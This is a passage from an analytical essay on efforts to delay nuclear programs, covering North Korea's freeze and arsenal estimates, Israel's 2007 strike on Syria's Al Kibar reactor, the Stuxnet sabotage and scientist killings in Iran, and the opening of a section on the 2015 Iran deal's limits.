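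Outsiders knew at once that the inspectors had gone, almost four years before the first test, but they had no way to stop North Korea. The danger to Seoul still ruled out a strike, and Hecker writes that China would not support sanctions severe enough to force the government to submit. China feared American intervention in North Korea more than it feared a North Korean bomb. The United States, North Korea and four neighboring countries began talks in 2003, and in 2005 North Korea agreed in principle to give up its weapons. It walked out of the talks after the United States imposed financial sanctions.

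North Korea tested a plutonium bomb in October 2006. Its yield was slightly below one kiloton, compared with about 21 kilotons for the Nagasaki bomb. A second test in May 2009 reached 2 to 4 kilotons. Hecker says North Korea could build a bomb quickly once it had plutonium because it had already tested the non-nuclear parts. There is evidence of such tests at Yongbyon in the 1980s. The freeze stopped plutonium production, but the CIA judged that North Korea continued its weapons program during that time.

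### The arsenal since 2006

Hecker and Serbin (2021) estimate in *North Korea Hinge Points* that the country had no nuclear weapons in 2000, enough material for four to six in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020. In September 2017, North Korea conducted its sixth and most recent nuclear test, probably of a hydrogen bomb, with a yield of 200 to 250 kilotons.

The most widely used current estimate, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), is that North Korea may have assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026 and has enough material for at least 30 more. Other estimates vary widely. President Trump said in August 2026 that North Korea had 57 weapons, and South Korea's defense minister responded with a range of 80 to 120, which he later attributed to a private institute, according to The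 Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). A researcher at a South Korean defense institute put the number at 127 to 150, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (2025).

Uranium now probably accounts for most of North Korea's weapons material. SIPRI's yearbook lists about 40 kg of plutonium, or five significant quantities, and 330 to 1,860 kg of highly enriched uranium, or roughly 12 to 66 significant quantities if the uranium is weapons-grade. 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) describes a new hall at Yongbyon that could add 100 to 200 kg a year, enough for at least four to eight more bombs. In November 2026 Kim Jong Un called for more weapons, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026).

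North Korea's plutonium program has never reached the scale the country was building toward in 1994, but the uranium enrichment program it developed out of inspectors' sight has grown to replace it.

### Did Washington waste the freeze, or did North Korea outlast it?

Defenders of the Agreed Framework say it worked until the United States dropped it. According to the Carnegie Endowment, General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate in 1998 that the agreement had stopped reprocessing, secured the fuel rods and put inspectors on the site. Wit, Poneman and Gallucci also think it made Korea more stable, but in a book extract published by the Center for American Progress, they call North Korea's uranium program "utterly incompatible with the Agreed Framework".

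Hecker is more critical of Washington, arguing that it ended the agreement over a uranium program still years away from producing a bomb and so let North Korea restart a plutonium program that needed only months. In his view, the centrifuges justified confronting North Korea but not ending the plutonium freeze.

Critics say the United States paid for a freeze that North Korea always meant to be temporary. In March 2003 Bush said that the United States had honored its side of the agreement and North Korea had not, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Dilemma*, full IAEA inspections should have begun by May 2002 under the reactor construction schedule, but they never did. On this account, North Korea could not let inspectors discover what had happened to its early plutonium, and the deal broke down when North Korea realized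 that Bush would insist on inspections.

Bush was wrong about the American record. According to Leon Sigal, who has written extensively about the negotiations, Congress failed to fund key parts of the agreement and the oil seldom arrived on schedule. He considers Washington's failure to normalize relations the more serious breach. North Korea caused some of the delay itself. In 1996, for example, one of its spy submarines entered the waters of South Korea, which was one of the suppliers of the new reactors. By 2000 Albright and Higgins expected the first reactor in 2007, four years late.

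Setting these delays beside the uranium effort helps to test the two accounts.

| Date | The agreement | The uranium effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–97 | Funding and reactor work fall behind, and North Korea threatens in 1997 to break the deal | Possible small-scale experiments |
| 1998 | Congress balks at $35 million for oil | Pakistani centrifuges begin to arrive, by Secretary of State Colin Powell's dating |
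| Late 2000 | A senior North Korean visits the White House, and both sides renounce "hostile intent" | The centrifuge program begins, by the CIA's dating |
| 2001 | The Bush administration takes office, opposed to the deal | North Korea seeks materials in large quantities |

The American delays came before the Pakistani centrifuges, which fits Sigal's view that North Korea was reacting to broken promises. But the CIA dates the start of the centrifuge program to late 2000, close to the high point of relations between the United States and North Korea. That would have been an odd time to begin if North Korea had turned to uranium only because diplomacy was failing. The CIA's date is approximate, however, and the large purchases came after Bush took office.

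The critics' view that North Korea was only playing for time does not easily explain why it stopped work on two reactors that could have supplied plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. North Korea may have thought it could not afford to finish them, in which case the concession was worth little. No available evidence from inside the government shows whether it believed this.

In *Hinge Points*, Hecker and Serbin explain both the freeze and the evasion with what they call a dual-track strategy. They argue that North Korea seriously wanted better relations with the United States but kept a nuclear option in case it did not get them. This fits the dates better than the view that North Korea was simply reacting or that it followed a fixed plan to cheat. It also implies that the outcome depended partly on how Washington behaved, which is harder to establish. The Arms Control Association's review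 of the book, also titled *Hinge Points*, notes that the argument assumes cooperation was possible with the right incentives. Hecker wrote in 2010, after North Korea had tested two bombs, that it would not sell its bombs at any price.

### What the eight years were used for

North Korea used the time to survive a famine, install a new leader, develop longer-range missiles and acquire centrifuges. The United States made little progress on the political promises until a policy review by Perry, who had left office, led to the White House visit of October 2000. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright went to Pyongyang a few weeks later. By then, six of the freeze's eight years had passed and the Clinton administration had three months left.

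The delay could have lasted only if the two sides had removed the spent fuel from North Korea. When the agreement collapsed, the fuel rods gave North Korea enough plutonium for six to eight bombs within months. Without them, it would have had only its small reactor, which took about a year to produce enough plutonium for one bomb. Negotiators had left the rods' removal for later because North Korea wanted to keep its leverage until it received the reactors it had been promised. The 2015 Iran deal, by contrast, required Iran to get rid of most of its enriched uranium at the start.

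Removing the rods would not have dealt with the centrifuges. That would have required inspectors to search beyond Yongbyon, and North Korea had resisted such access since 1992. The United States could still have kept the plutonium frozen while it argued about uranium. North Korea did not show outsiders a modern centrifuge plant until Hecker's visit in November 2010, eight years after Kelly's accusation. It may have hidden an earlier one, but all the evidence suggests that its first bombs used plutonium from the reactor it had shut down in return for American aid.

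## Israel's 2007 strike on Syria's Al Kibar reactor

From the early 2000s, North Korea helped Syria secretly build a copy of its Yongbyon reactor at Al Kibar, a remote site near the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. Nobody has found evidence that Syria tried again, whereas Saddam Hussein ordered a secret weapons program within months of losing the Osirak reactor.

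### A copy of Yongbyon

Syria first tried to buy a reactor openly. In the 1990s President Hafez al-Assad approached Argentina and Russia, but the deals collapsed under American pressure, according to Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012), which draws on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. His son Bashar succeeded him in 2000 and received a delegation from North Korea, which had long sold Syria missiles.

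Israel noticed the project late. *The Destruction of Al Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) reports that analysts at the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, said in February 2004 that Syria had a nuclear program, but the agency's head, Meir Dagan, was skeptical. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) reports that Amos Yadlin, who led Israeli military intelligence at the time of the strike, rated Israel's knowledge in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100". In early March 2007 Mossad agents broke into the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, and copied about three dozen photographs from his computer. The photographs showed North Korean workers inside the Al Kibar building and many of the same engineering features as the reactor at Yongbyon, a model that only North Korea had built in the previous 35 years.

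American analysts matched the photographs to satellite images. A CIA team assigned to challenge the finding concluded, "If it's not a nuclear reactor, then it's a fake nuclear reactor." The Institute for Science and International Security (2009) reported that a North Korean company, Namchongang, had helped Syria procure materials. In 2026 a former director at Syria's military research center said North Korea had provided "the most important part of the expertise, design and technical assistance". According to some Israeli accounts, Iran paid for the reactor, but neither the IAEA nor the US government has confirmed this.

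Israeli military intelligence estimated that the reactor was about two months from start-up, and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in 2026 that only the fuel had yet to be loaded, according to The Brussels Times' *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons* (2026).

Israel had about two months to strike the reactor before it started running, although Syria was at least a year and a half from a weapon. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert wanted to act before then because he feared that bombing a running reactor would contaminate the Euphrates. If the reactor had matched Yongbyon's 6 kg of plutonium a year, Syria would have needed about 16 months of operation to make one significant quantity, and then a plant to separate it. Nobody had found such a plant.

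### Why the United States declined

Olmert first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. CIA director Michael Hayden told Bush that the agency could think of no use for the reactor except making weapons material. But the CIA hadn't found a reprocessing plant or any work on a warhead, so it expressed only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons program. Bush had invaded Iraq four years earlier over weapons that did not exist. He told Olmert he could not justify an attack "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program".

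Bush's advisers had other reasons for caution. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice feared a wider war with Syria and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Israel had fought in 2006, and was trying to keep nuclear talks with North Korea going. In July Bush decided to send Assad an ultimatum to start dismantling the reactor under the supervision of the Security Council's five permanent members.

Olmert rejected this plan because Assad could stall until the reactor was running. Several of Bush's own officials shared that worry. Elliott Abrams, a deputy national security adviser, asked what would stop Assad from putting air defenses around the site, or a kindergarten next to it, once he knew outsiders had found it. Bush never gave Israel permission to attack, but he did not object, and he promised to keep the matter secret.

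### A raid that nobody claimed

Israeli planners considered a large air raid, a smaller one and a ground attack by special forces. They chose the smaller air raid because they thought Assad would be less likely to retaliate against an attack that drew little attention. Psychologists who had profiled him for the military advised Israel not to claim the strike, so that he could deny it had happened. Officials called this a "zone of denial". If Assad announced that Israel had destroyed a reactor, he would also be admitting that he had hidden one from the IAEA.

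Eight Israeli aircraft dropped 17 tons of explosives shortly before one in the morning, killing at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen. Syria's state news agency said the planes had dropped some ammunition in "deserted areas" before air defenses drove them off. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that they had hit an unused military building.

Israel and the United States said almost nothing for seven months after the strike. The Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* points out that other governments barely reacted, in contrast to the outcry over Osirak. In April 2008 American officials published photographs and accused Syria and North Korea of building a reactor. Israel did not admit its role until March 2018, when Assad had been fighting a civil war for seven years.

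Assad never retaliated. World Politics Review's *The Lessons of Israel's 2007 Strike on a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor* credits silence about the strike with preventing a larger conflict. That is plausible, but Assad may have held back anyway. He had stayed out of the 2006 war in Lebanon, and in 2008 he was negotiating indirectly with Israel through Turkey. He also did not retaliate after the United States made the accusation public in April 2008, but by then he had denied everything for months and could go on doing so.

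But the silence also gave Syria time to level the site before inspectors arrived in 2008. Grossi thinks it "very possible" that the Syrians set off explosions of their own to obstruct an investigation, according to Zappei and Colborne (2026), in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*.

### What inspectors found

IAEA inspectors collected uranium particles at Al Kibar in 2008. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions, but their chemical composition did not fit that explanation. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported the country to the Security Council. Syria refused for years to cooperate over three related sites, but Assad's government let inspectors take samples there in 2024.

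Rebels overthrew Assad that December. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised inspectors unrestricted access (Kroepke, 2025, *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites*). The 2024 samples from one of the three sites contained processed natural uranium, some of it consistent with converting ore concentrate into uranium oxide (Arms Control Association, 2025).

The largest discovery came in 2026, when Syria told the IAEA on 17 July about an undeclared site. Grossi went there in August. Inspectors found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons in finished fuel rods. They had to "tear down walls" to reach it, according to *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026).

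The IAEA's report of 1 September 2026 confirmed that Syria had been building a reactor at Al Kibar and had made the fuel at a plant inside the country (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Excavators had by then uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The agency also linked one of the three related sites to "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The IAEA did not report that Syria had separated plutonium.

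On 9 September the board closed the case without objection. Inspectors still do not know when Syria made the fuel rods or who looked after them later, and Britain has asked for more information about where the uranium came from. Grossi said he had no instructions to investigate North Korea's role further.

The uranium is under IAEA seals and cameras. Syria says the material will stay in the country, although Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had earlier reported an agreement to remove nuclear material from a hidden store called "Site 99", apparently the same place. Israel bombed the entrances to Site 99 soon after Assad fell and later threatened to bomb it again. Syria's new officials told Washington they had not known the site held nuclear material.

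### Why Syria did not start again

Before 2025, the lack of any known new program was weak evidence that Syria had given up, because outsiders had missed the reactor until it was nearly finished. In 2013 the Carnegie Endowment was still warning that the IAEA could not establish where the reactor's fuel was. The evidence is better now because the new government has a strong incentive to expose its predecessor's secrets. Inspectors who visited two further sites in August 2026 saw no nuclear material or equipment, though Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, reported that they were still waiting for sample results. Syria almost certainly could not have hidden a second reactor, though small-scale research could have gone unnoticed.

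Four conditions might explain why Syria stopped. Iraq shared some of them in 1981.

| Condition | Syria after 2007 | Iraq after 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on one foreign supplier | Yes, North Korea | Yes for the reactor, which came from France, but Iraq found another route |
| Little domestic expertise | Partly, since Syria could make fuel | No, it had physicists who could start an enrichment program |
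| No public humiliation | Yes for seven months, then Syria's denials | No, Israel claimed the raid |
| Civil war | Yes, but only from 2011 | No, but Iraq was at war with Iran |

Dependence on a foreign supplier is the strongest explanation, but Iraq's case shows that it is not enough on its own. Iraq could not replace Osirak without France either, but its own scientists could switch to enriching uranium. A strike on an imported plant is therefore likely to have a lasting effect only if the state also lacks a second route to bomb material that it can build itself. Syria had tons of natural uranium, but without a reactor or an enrichment plant it could not turn any of it into bomb material. Yadlin has said that Israel reasoned this way in 2007 and concentrated on the reactor building, expecting any uranium in Syria to lose its value once the reactor was gone.

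American officials said in April 2008 that they had information suggesting North Korea had continued to help Syria after the raid. North Korea could have supplied another reactor, but the first had taken five or six years to build. If the two countries had started again at once and worked at the same pace, they would have finished in 2012 or 2013. After the American disclosure, several intelligence agencies would also have known how to recognize the new reactor.

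The 2026 discoveries weaken the claim that Syria lacked expertise. Arms Control Wonk's *Norks May Have Shipped Syria U Fuel* (2008) reported a working theory at the IAEA that North Korea had supplied the fuel. Syria made it domestically, though nobody has established how much North Koreans helped. The country also had a small Chinese research reactor and a pilot plant for extracting uranium from phosphates. But the secret project divided its work so strictly that Syrian specialists could not see how their tasks fitted into the whole, which left them poorly prepared to rebuild the reactor by themselves.

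Brigadier General Mohammed Suleiman, whom Israeli accounts identify as the project's manager, probably knew the most about it. An Israeli sniper killed him at a beach resort in August 2008, whereas Iraq still had its leading physicist, Jafar, after Israel's 1981 strike. Suleiman's death may have affected Syria's chances of starting again as much as the bombing did, but the two events were only eleven months apart, too close to separate their effects.

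The secrecy around the strike better explains why Assad did not retaliate than why he did not rebuild. He could have let the strike go unanswered and still secretly ordered a new program, which would have been easier to hide if nobody was discussing the first one. Sparing his pride may have removed one motive for rebuilding, but his original reasons for wanting the reactor remained.

The civil war does not explain why Syria built no new reactor in the three and a half years of relative peace after the raid. Saddam took only three months to order a covert program after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. From 2011 the war probably did rule out a new reactor, because Assad was losing control of much of the country. Iraq expanded its weapons program despite its war with Iran, but its government was never in comparable danger of losing the territory where it would have had to build.

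### What the delay was worth

The most striking argument for the raid is that Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Syria and Iraq, took control of the Al Kibar site in 2014. If the reactor had started at the beginning of 2008 and matched Yongbyon's output, it would have made about 18 kg of plutonium (roughly two significant quantities) by early 2011 and nearly 40 kg (roughly five) by mid-2014.

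Islamic State could not have turned the reactor's spent fuel into a weapon, according to The National Interest's *Did the Israeli Air Force Stop Syria From Getting Nuclear Weapons?*, and Assad's army would probably have defended a working reactor harder than it defended the bombed site. Highly radioactive fuel in a war zone would still have been dangerous. A greater danger was that Assad might have built a reprocessing plant and a bomb by the time the uprising began. Bush's ultimatum might also have prevented that, and a supervised dismantling could have dealt with the fuel that the raid left behind, but only if Assad had complied before the reactor started.

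In 2007 Israeli leaders knew that the reactor held no fuel, that it stood far from Syria's biggest cities and that North Korea had designed it. They also knew that Syria had failed to buy a reactor elsewhere and that Assad had avoided war the year before. Nobody could have counted on a civil war or the rise of Islamic State, but on this evidence the Israelis could reasonably expect a strike to delay Syria by about five years, the time it would take to build another reactor.

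Israel's leaders could not be sure how Assad would respond. The cabinet resolution ordering the strike mentioned the possibility of war, and Defense Minister Ehud Barak had wanted to wait so that the army could prepare for one. Israel was lucky to find the reactor in time. If the Mossad had obtained its photographs of the reactor six months later, the reactor would probably have been running. Barak thought a careful attack soon after start-up would not contaminate the Euphrates, but Prime Minister Ehud Olmert persuaded the cabinet not to take that risk.

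*The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, lists possible regime change among the reasons not to strike. Syria's regime fell seventeen years after the strike. A government that left the reactor intact and waited would have had to keep Assad from using the plutonium for nearly all of that time.

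## Stuxnet and the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges

While Israel was planning its raid on Syria, it was also working with the United States to sabotage Iran's main enrichment plant, at Natanz. Sabotage costs far less than a war, and a government can deny it, but its effect is hard to measure. Estimates of the delay caused by the best-known case, a computer worm called Stuxnet, range from nothing to five years.

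David Sanger described the operation in a 2012 New York Times article, *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, excerpted by D'Ascanio (2015). In 2006 President Bush had few good options against Iran, because his European allies disagreed about sanctions and few people would have believed new American accusations after the Iraq War. The US National Security Agency and an Israeli unit built a computer worm and tested it on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered. At Iran's Natanz plant, it changed the centrifuges' speed until many broke, while the control room's instruments showed normal operation. The first attacks, in 2008, were small, and their planners wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts or their own engineers. President Obama stepped up the attacks. In the summer of 2010 the worm spread around the world by accident, and security researchers named it Stuxnet.

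### The broken centrifuges

Over about six months from late 2009, IAEA cameras at Natanz recorded workers removing more than a tenth of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges and bringing in hundreds of new ones, according to *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011). *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) puts the loss at about 1,000. The worst damage was in the plant's second module, where inspectors found disconnected machines in 11 of the 18 cascades at the end of January 2010, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010).

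Iran's IR-1 centrifuges often broke even without sabotage, at a rate of up to 10% a year, or about 870 of the plant's machines. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the losses beyond that, but in 2010 they could not rule out a batch of badly made parts.

Sanger's sources later confirmed an attack, but they dated the loss of nearly 1,000 machines to the summer of 2010, when the IAEA's counts show no comparable drop. They may have had the date wrong, or Iran may have replaced a second set of broken machines before the next count. Later that year, on 16 November, no centrifuges at the plant were enriching, according to an IAEA report in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010). Iran had 28 cascades running again within six days and never explained the halt.

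The table shows the number of centrifuges and the plant's output of low-enriched uranium. Jones (2011) calculated most of the output figures from IAEA data in *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*. The machine counts in the first row are from *IAEA Report on Iran* (Albright and Shire, 2009), and the last row is based on *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011).

| Date | Centrifuges installed | Centrifuges enriching | Output (kg of uranium a month) |
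|---|---|---|---|
| End of May 2009 | at least 7,052 | 4,920 | 53 |
| 2 November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | 57 |
| 29 January 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 | 78 |
| 5 November 2010 | 8,426 | up to 4,816 | 91 |
| Year to August 2011 | about 8,000 | about 5,900 | about 100 |

Between May 2009 and January 2010 the number of centrifuges enriching fell by almost a quarter, but output rose by almost half.

### How long was the delay?

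Obama administration officials estimated that the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, according to The Irish Times' *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*, which also carried Sanger's reporting. Some experts inside and outside the government doubted this. The security company Kaspersky Lab suggested a delay of five years or more, while Jones thought there had been none. He calculated that even if output had fallen in proportion to the number of machines, Iran would have lost only about four months of production.

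Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, made the fullest case against the official estimate in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), which called the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive. She relied on the IAEA's physical inventories, in which inspectors check how much uranium a plant holds, and found that the plant's performance had improved every year. She also argued that Stuxnet had been "of net benefit to Iran" if its government wanted a bomb, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*. The attack made Iran more careful about protecting its plants, and other governments wrongly believed the program was crippled. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) reported that the attack also exposed weaknesses Iran might not otherwise have found.

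Both sides are using the same IAEA data, but whether they find a delay depends on whether they count centrifuges or measure uranium output. Iran did not have 4,920 centrifuges enriching again until some time between November 2010 and February 2011, 17 to 21 months after it first reached that number. That delay is close to the administration's estimate, but it does not appear in uranium output, which never fell.

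Output rose because each machine was producing more. Albright and Walrond calculated that the average centrifuge delivered about 0.6 SWU a year in the autumn of 2009 and about 0.9 in early 2010. The average may have risen because the worm mostly broke the plant's worst machines, which would fit with its fall to 0.74 after Iran brought the damaged module back into use. But losing bad machines cannot explain the rise in total output. The cascades enriching in January 2010 were nearly the same ones as in November, so they must have been working better. Iran may have learned to run them more efficiently, or the worm may have been reducing their output in 2009 and then stopped.

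It is even harder to know what Iran would have produced without the attack. Sanger told Michigan Public (2012) that we "will never know" whether Iran would have built far better centrifuges if it had not been struggling to explain why its machines were breaking. Barzashka conceded that growth might have been faster without Stuxnet.

A rough calculation shows how much the estimated delay depends on what Iran would have produced without Stuxnet. Iran produced about 930 kg of low-enriched uranium between 22 November 2009 and 31 October 2010. The table compares that amount with three guesses at its output without Stuxnet. The second and third assume that every machine would have been as productive as those enriching in January 2010. The delay is the extra time Iran would have needed after October 2010 to catch up, at 91 kg a month.

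| What Iran would have done without the attack | Uranium produced | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kept producing 57 kg a month, as in autumn 2009 | about 640 kg | None (Iran was three months ahead) |
| Kept 4,920 centrifuges enriching, as in May 2009 | about 1,150 kg | 2 to 3 months |
| Run all 8,692 centrifuges it had installed | about 2,030 kg | 1 year |

The last guess is generous to the saboteurs, because Iran had never run nearly that many centrifuges at once. But Iran had been installing machines quickly until November 2009, and the total then stayed below its peak until at least August 2011. According to Dawn, the Institute for Science and International Security concluded in February 2011 that Stuxnet had helped slow the plant's expansion but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. Sanctions may also have slowed the expansion. Albright and Walrond reported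 that Iran was short of a special steel it needed for the IR-1. That shortage makes it harder to credit Stuxnet with the whole slowdown, but it also means that replacing the broken machines took scarce steel.

The delay to a first bomb was shorter. By Jones's estimate, Iran needed 1,900 kg of low-enriched uranium to make enough weapons-grade material for one weapon, and it passed that mark in August 2010. Under the second and third guesses in the table, Iran would have passed it two to five months earlier without the attack.

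Barzashka's claim that Stuxnet did not reduce Iran's output is therefore well supported, but the attack may still have kept output from growing faster. Her claim that Iran benefited overall is more doubtful. Iran learned from the attack, but it also lost machines it could not easily replace and, by Sanger's account, fired staff and took working centrifuges offline while it looked for the fault.

### The killings of scientists

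PBS reported that by early 2011 foreign intelligence agencies also appeared to be killing Iranian nuclear experts. Between January 2010 and January 2012 attackers in Tehran killed four scientists, three of them with bombs, and wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi. Iran blamed Israel. Within three months of the attack on Abbasi, Iran put him in charge of its atomic energy organization.

The killings did not visibly slow enrichment. Three of the four scientists died between November 2010 and February 2012. Over the same period, the number of cascades enriching at Natanz rose from 29 to 52, according to the IAEA (2012). Iran also started enriching uranium to nearly 20% at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near Qom (Jones, *Facing the Reality of Iran as a De Facto Nuclear State*). But enrichment is a poor test of what the killings achieved, because by then it was factory work that many people knew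 how to do. Losing an expert would matter more in weapon design, which depends on fewer people and which inspectors cannot measure.

The most prominent victim was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier research on nuclear weapons. Attackers killed him near Tehran on 27 November 2020. Within a week Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20% and, unless other countries eased sanctions, to restrict inspections. Iran resumed enriching to 20% in January 2021. In February it told the IAEA that it would stop applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to sites a state has not declared (IAEA, 2021). Iranian legislators had been considering such a law before Fakhrizadeh's death, and the United States had reimposed sanctions in 2018, so the killing probably hastened these steps rather than caused them. The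 killing may have slowed any secret work, but it also left outsiders with less warning of it.

### Natanz in 2020 and 2021

In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iran called it sabotage and announced that it would build a replacement inside a nearby mountain.

On 11 April 2021 the power failed at the underground plant. Centrifuges have to slow down gradually, and a sudden stop can shake them apart, as Albright explained in Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. His institute later judged the damage major. Six weeks after the attack, only 20 cascades were working in the main plant, a sharp drop, according to Energy Bulletin.

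Iran blamed Israel and responded within two days. On 13 April it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60% for the first time, according to SIPRI's *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?* Crisis Group reports that Iran also promised to replace the broken machines and add 1,000 more with 50% greater capacity. Inspectors confirmed on 17 April that 60% enrichment had begun, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021).

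Iran's move to 60% enrichment shortened its path to a bomb more than one might expect from the percentages. Most of the enrichment work is done by 20%, and going from 20% to 60% does most of the rest. For every 1,000 atoms of the original uranium, that step removes about 23 of the 27 unwanted atoms still to be removed. Iran had made only 2.4 kg of 60% uranium by late May 2021, but it kept producing more, and General Kurilla based his one-week estimate in 2025 on this stock.

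The sabotage was only one of Iran's reasons for the move. Iran was negotiating in Vienna over American sanctions, and its government said it could quickly reverse the step if Washington lifted them, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Says 60% Enrichment Meant to Show Ability* (2021). It also said it wanted to show what it could do after the attack. Since Iran needed only six days to begin, it must already have had most of the means, and the blackout gave it an occasion and a justification to use them. The sabotage reduced the number of working centrifuges, but Iran's response shortened its breakout time by more than the loss of those machines had lengthened it.

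### What the saboteurs gained and what Iran learned

Sabotage takes fewer resources than war, but Stuxnet still required the intelligence services of two countries and a replica of Natanz spread across several American laboratories. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2016) used the operation to dispute the common view that computer attacks favor the attacker, a view she found especially doubtful when the target is physical equipment. Even so, the United States and Israel damaged a plant they would otherwise have had to bomb, without starting a war.

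Secrecy helped the attackers avoid retaliation. At first Iran did not know it had been attacked, and later its leaders played down the damage. In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only that the attackers had created problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Like Assad after the raid on Al Kibar, he had little reason to retaliate for an attack he wanted to play down. Iran could not hide the 2021 blackout, however, and responded to it at once.

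Stuxnet probably delayed Iran's enrichment by a few months, and by a year at most. Obama valued the attacks as his best hope of disrupting the program until sanctions reduced Iran's oil revenue. Sanctions did tighten, but enrichment recovered long before Iran agreed to any limits. Its stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, according to the Cato Institute, before Iran accepted the interim freeze that led to the 2015 nuclear deal. Stuxnet could therefore have helped diplomacy only by slowing enrichment early in the wait for an agreement.

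Iran also used the time to protect and improve its program. It had started protecting it before Stuxnet did any damage. In 2009 it told inspectors that it had begun building Fordow in 2007 as a backup in case someone bombed Natanz, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). Iran then made each act of sabotage harder to repeat, guarding its computers more closely after Stuxnet and moving centrifuge assembly underground after the 2020 explosion. The IR-1's poor performance, which Stuxnet may have made worse, also gave Iran a reason to develop better centrifuges. Because these enrich uranium faster, Iran would need fewer of them for a secret plant, and a smaller plant is easier to hide.

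## The 2015 Iran nuclear deal and the one-year target

Sabotage delayed Iran somewhat, but its enrichment program kept growing. By November 2013 Iran had installed 18,472 IR-1 centrifuges and about 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m, and it held about seven tons of low-enriched uranium gas, according to *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center. That month it accepted an interim freeze. In July 2015 it agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran would limit its nuclear program, mostly for ten to fifteen years, and the other governments would lift their nuclear-related sanctions.

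American officials estimated Iran's breakout time before the deal at two to three months and wanted to extend it to a year. Much of the argument over the deal was about whether it achieved this, how long breakout time would stay at a year, and whether a year was the right target.

### From a time target to a list of limits

In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, a former nuclear security official recalled that the US government told its negotiators to seek a breakout time of one year and hold it there for a decade or more. The official compared the number of centrifuges, the size of the uranium stock and its enrichment level to sliders, because negotiators could let one rise if they lowered another to keep the breakout time the same.

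Negotiators could let Iran keep more centrifuges and still meet the one-year target if Iran held less enriched uranium. The Obama administration first proposed letting Iran run 1,500 IR-1 centrifuges, according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), but Iran insisted on keeping many more. The final deal allowed 5,060, so Iran had to give up nearly all its enriched uranium.

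The table lists the main limits in the EEAS's *Annex I*, the part of the deal that covers nuclear measures (the EEAS is the European Union's diplomatic service). The periods began on 16 January 2016, when the deal took effect.

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 IR-1s, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Research on advanced centrifuges | Small-scale tests that add nothing to the uranium stock | 10 years |
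| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium stock | 300 kg of gas at up to 3.67% | 15 years |
| Fordow plant | No enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years |
| Plutonium | No reprocessing of spent fuel | 15 years |
| Centrifuge rotors and bellows | IAEA surveillance | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring | 25 years |
| Weapon design work, such as computer models of nuclear explosions | Prohibited | No end date |

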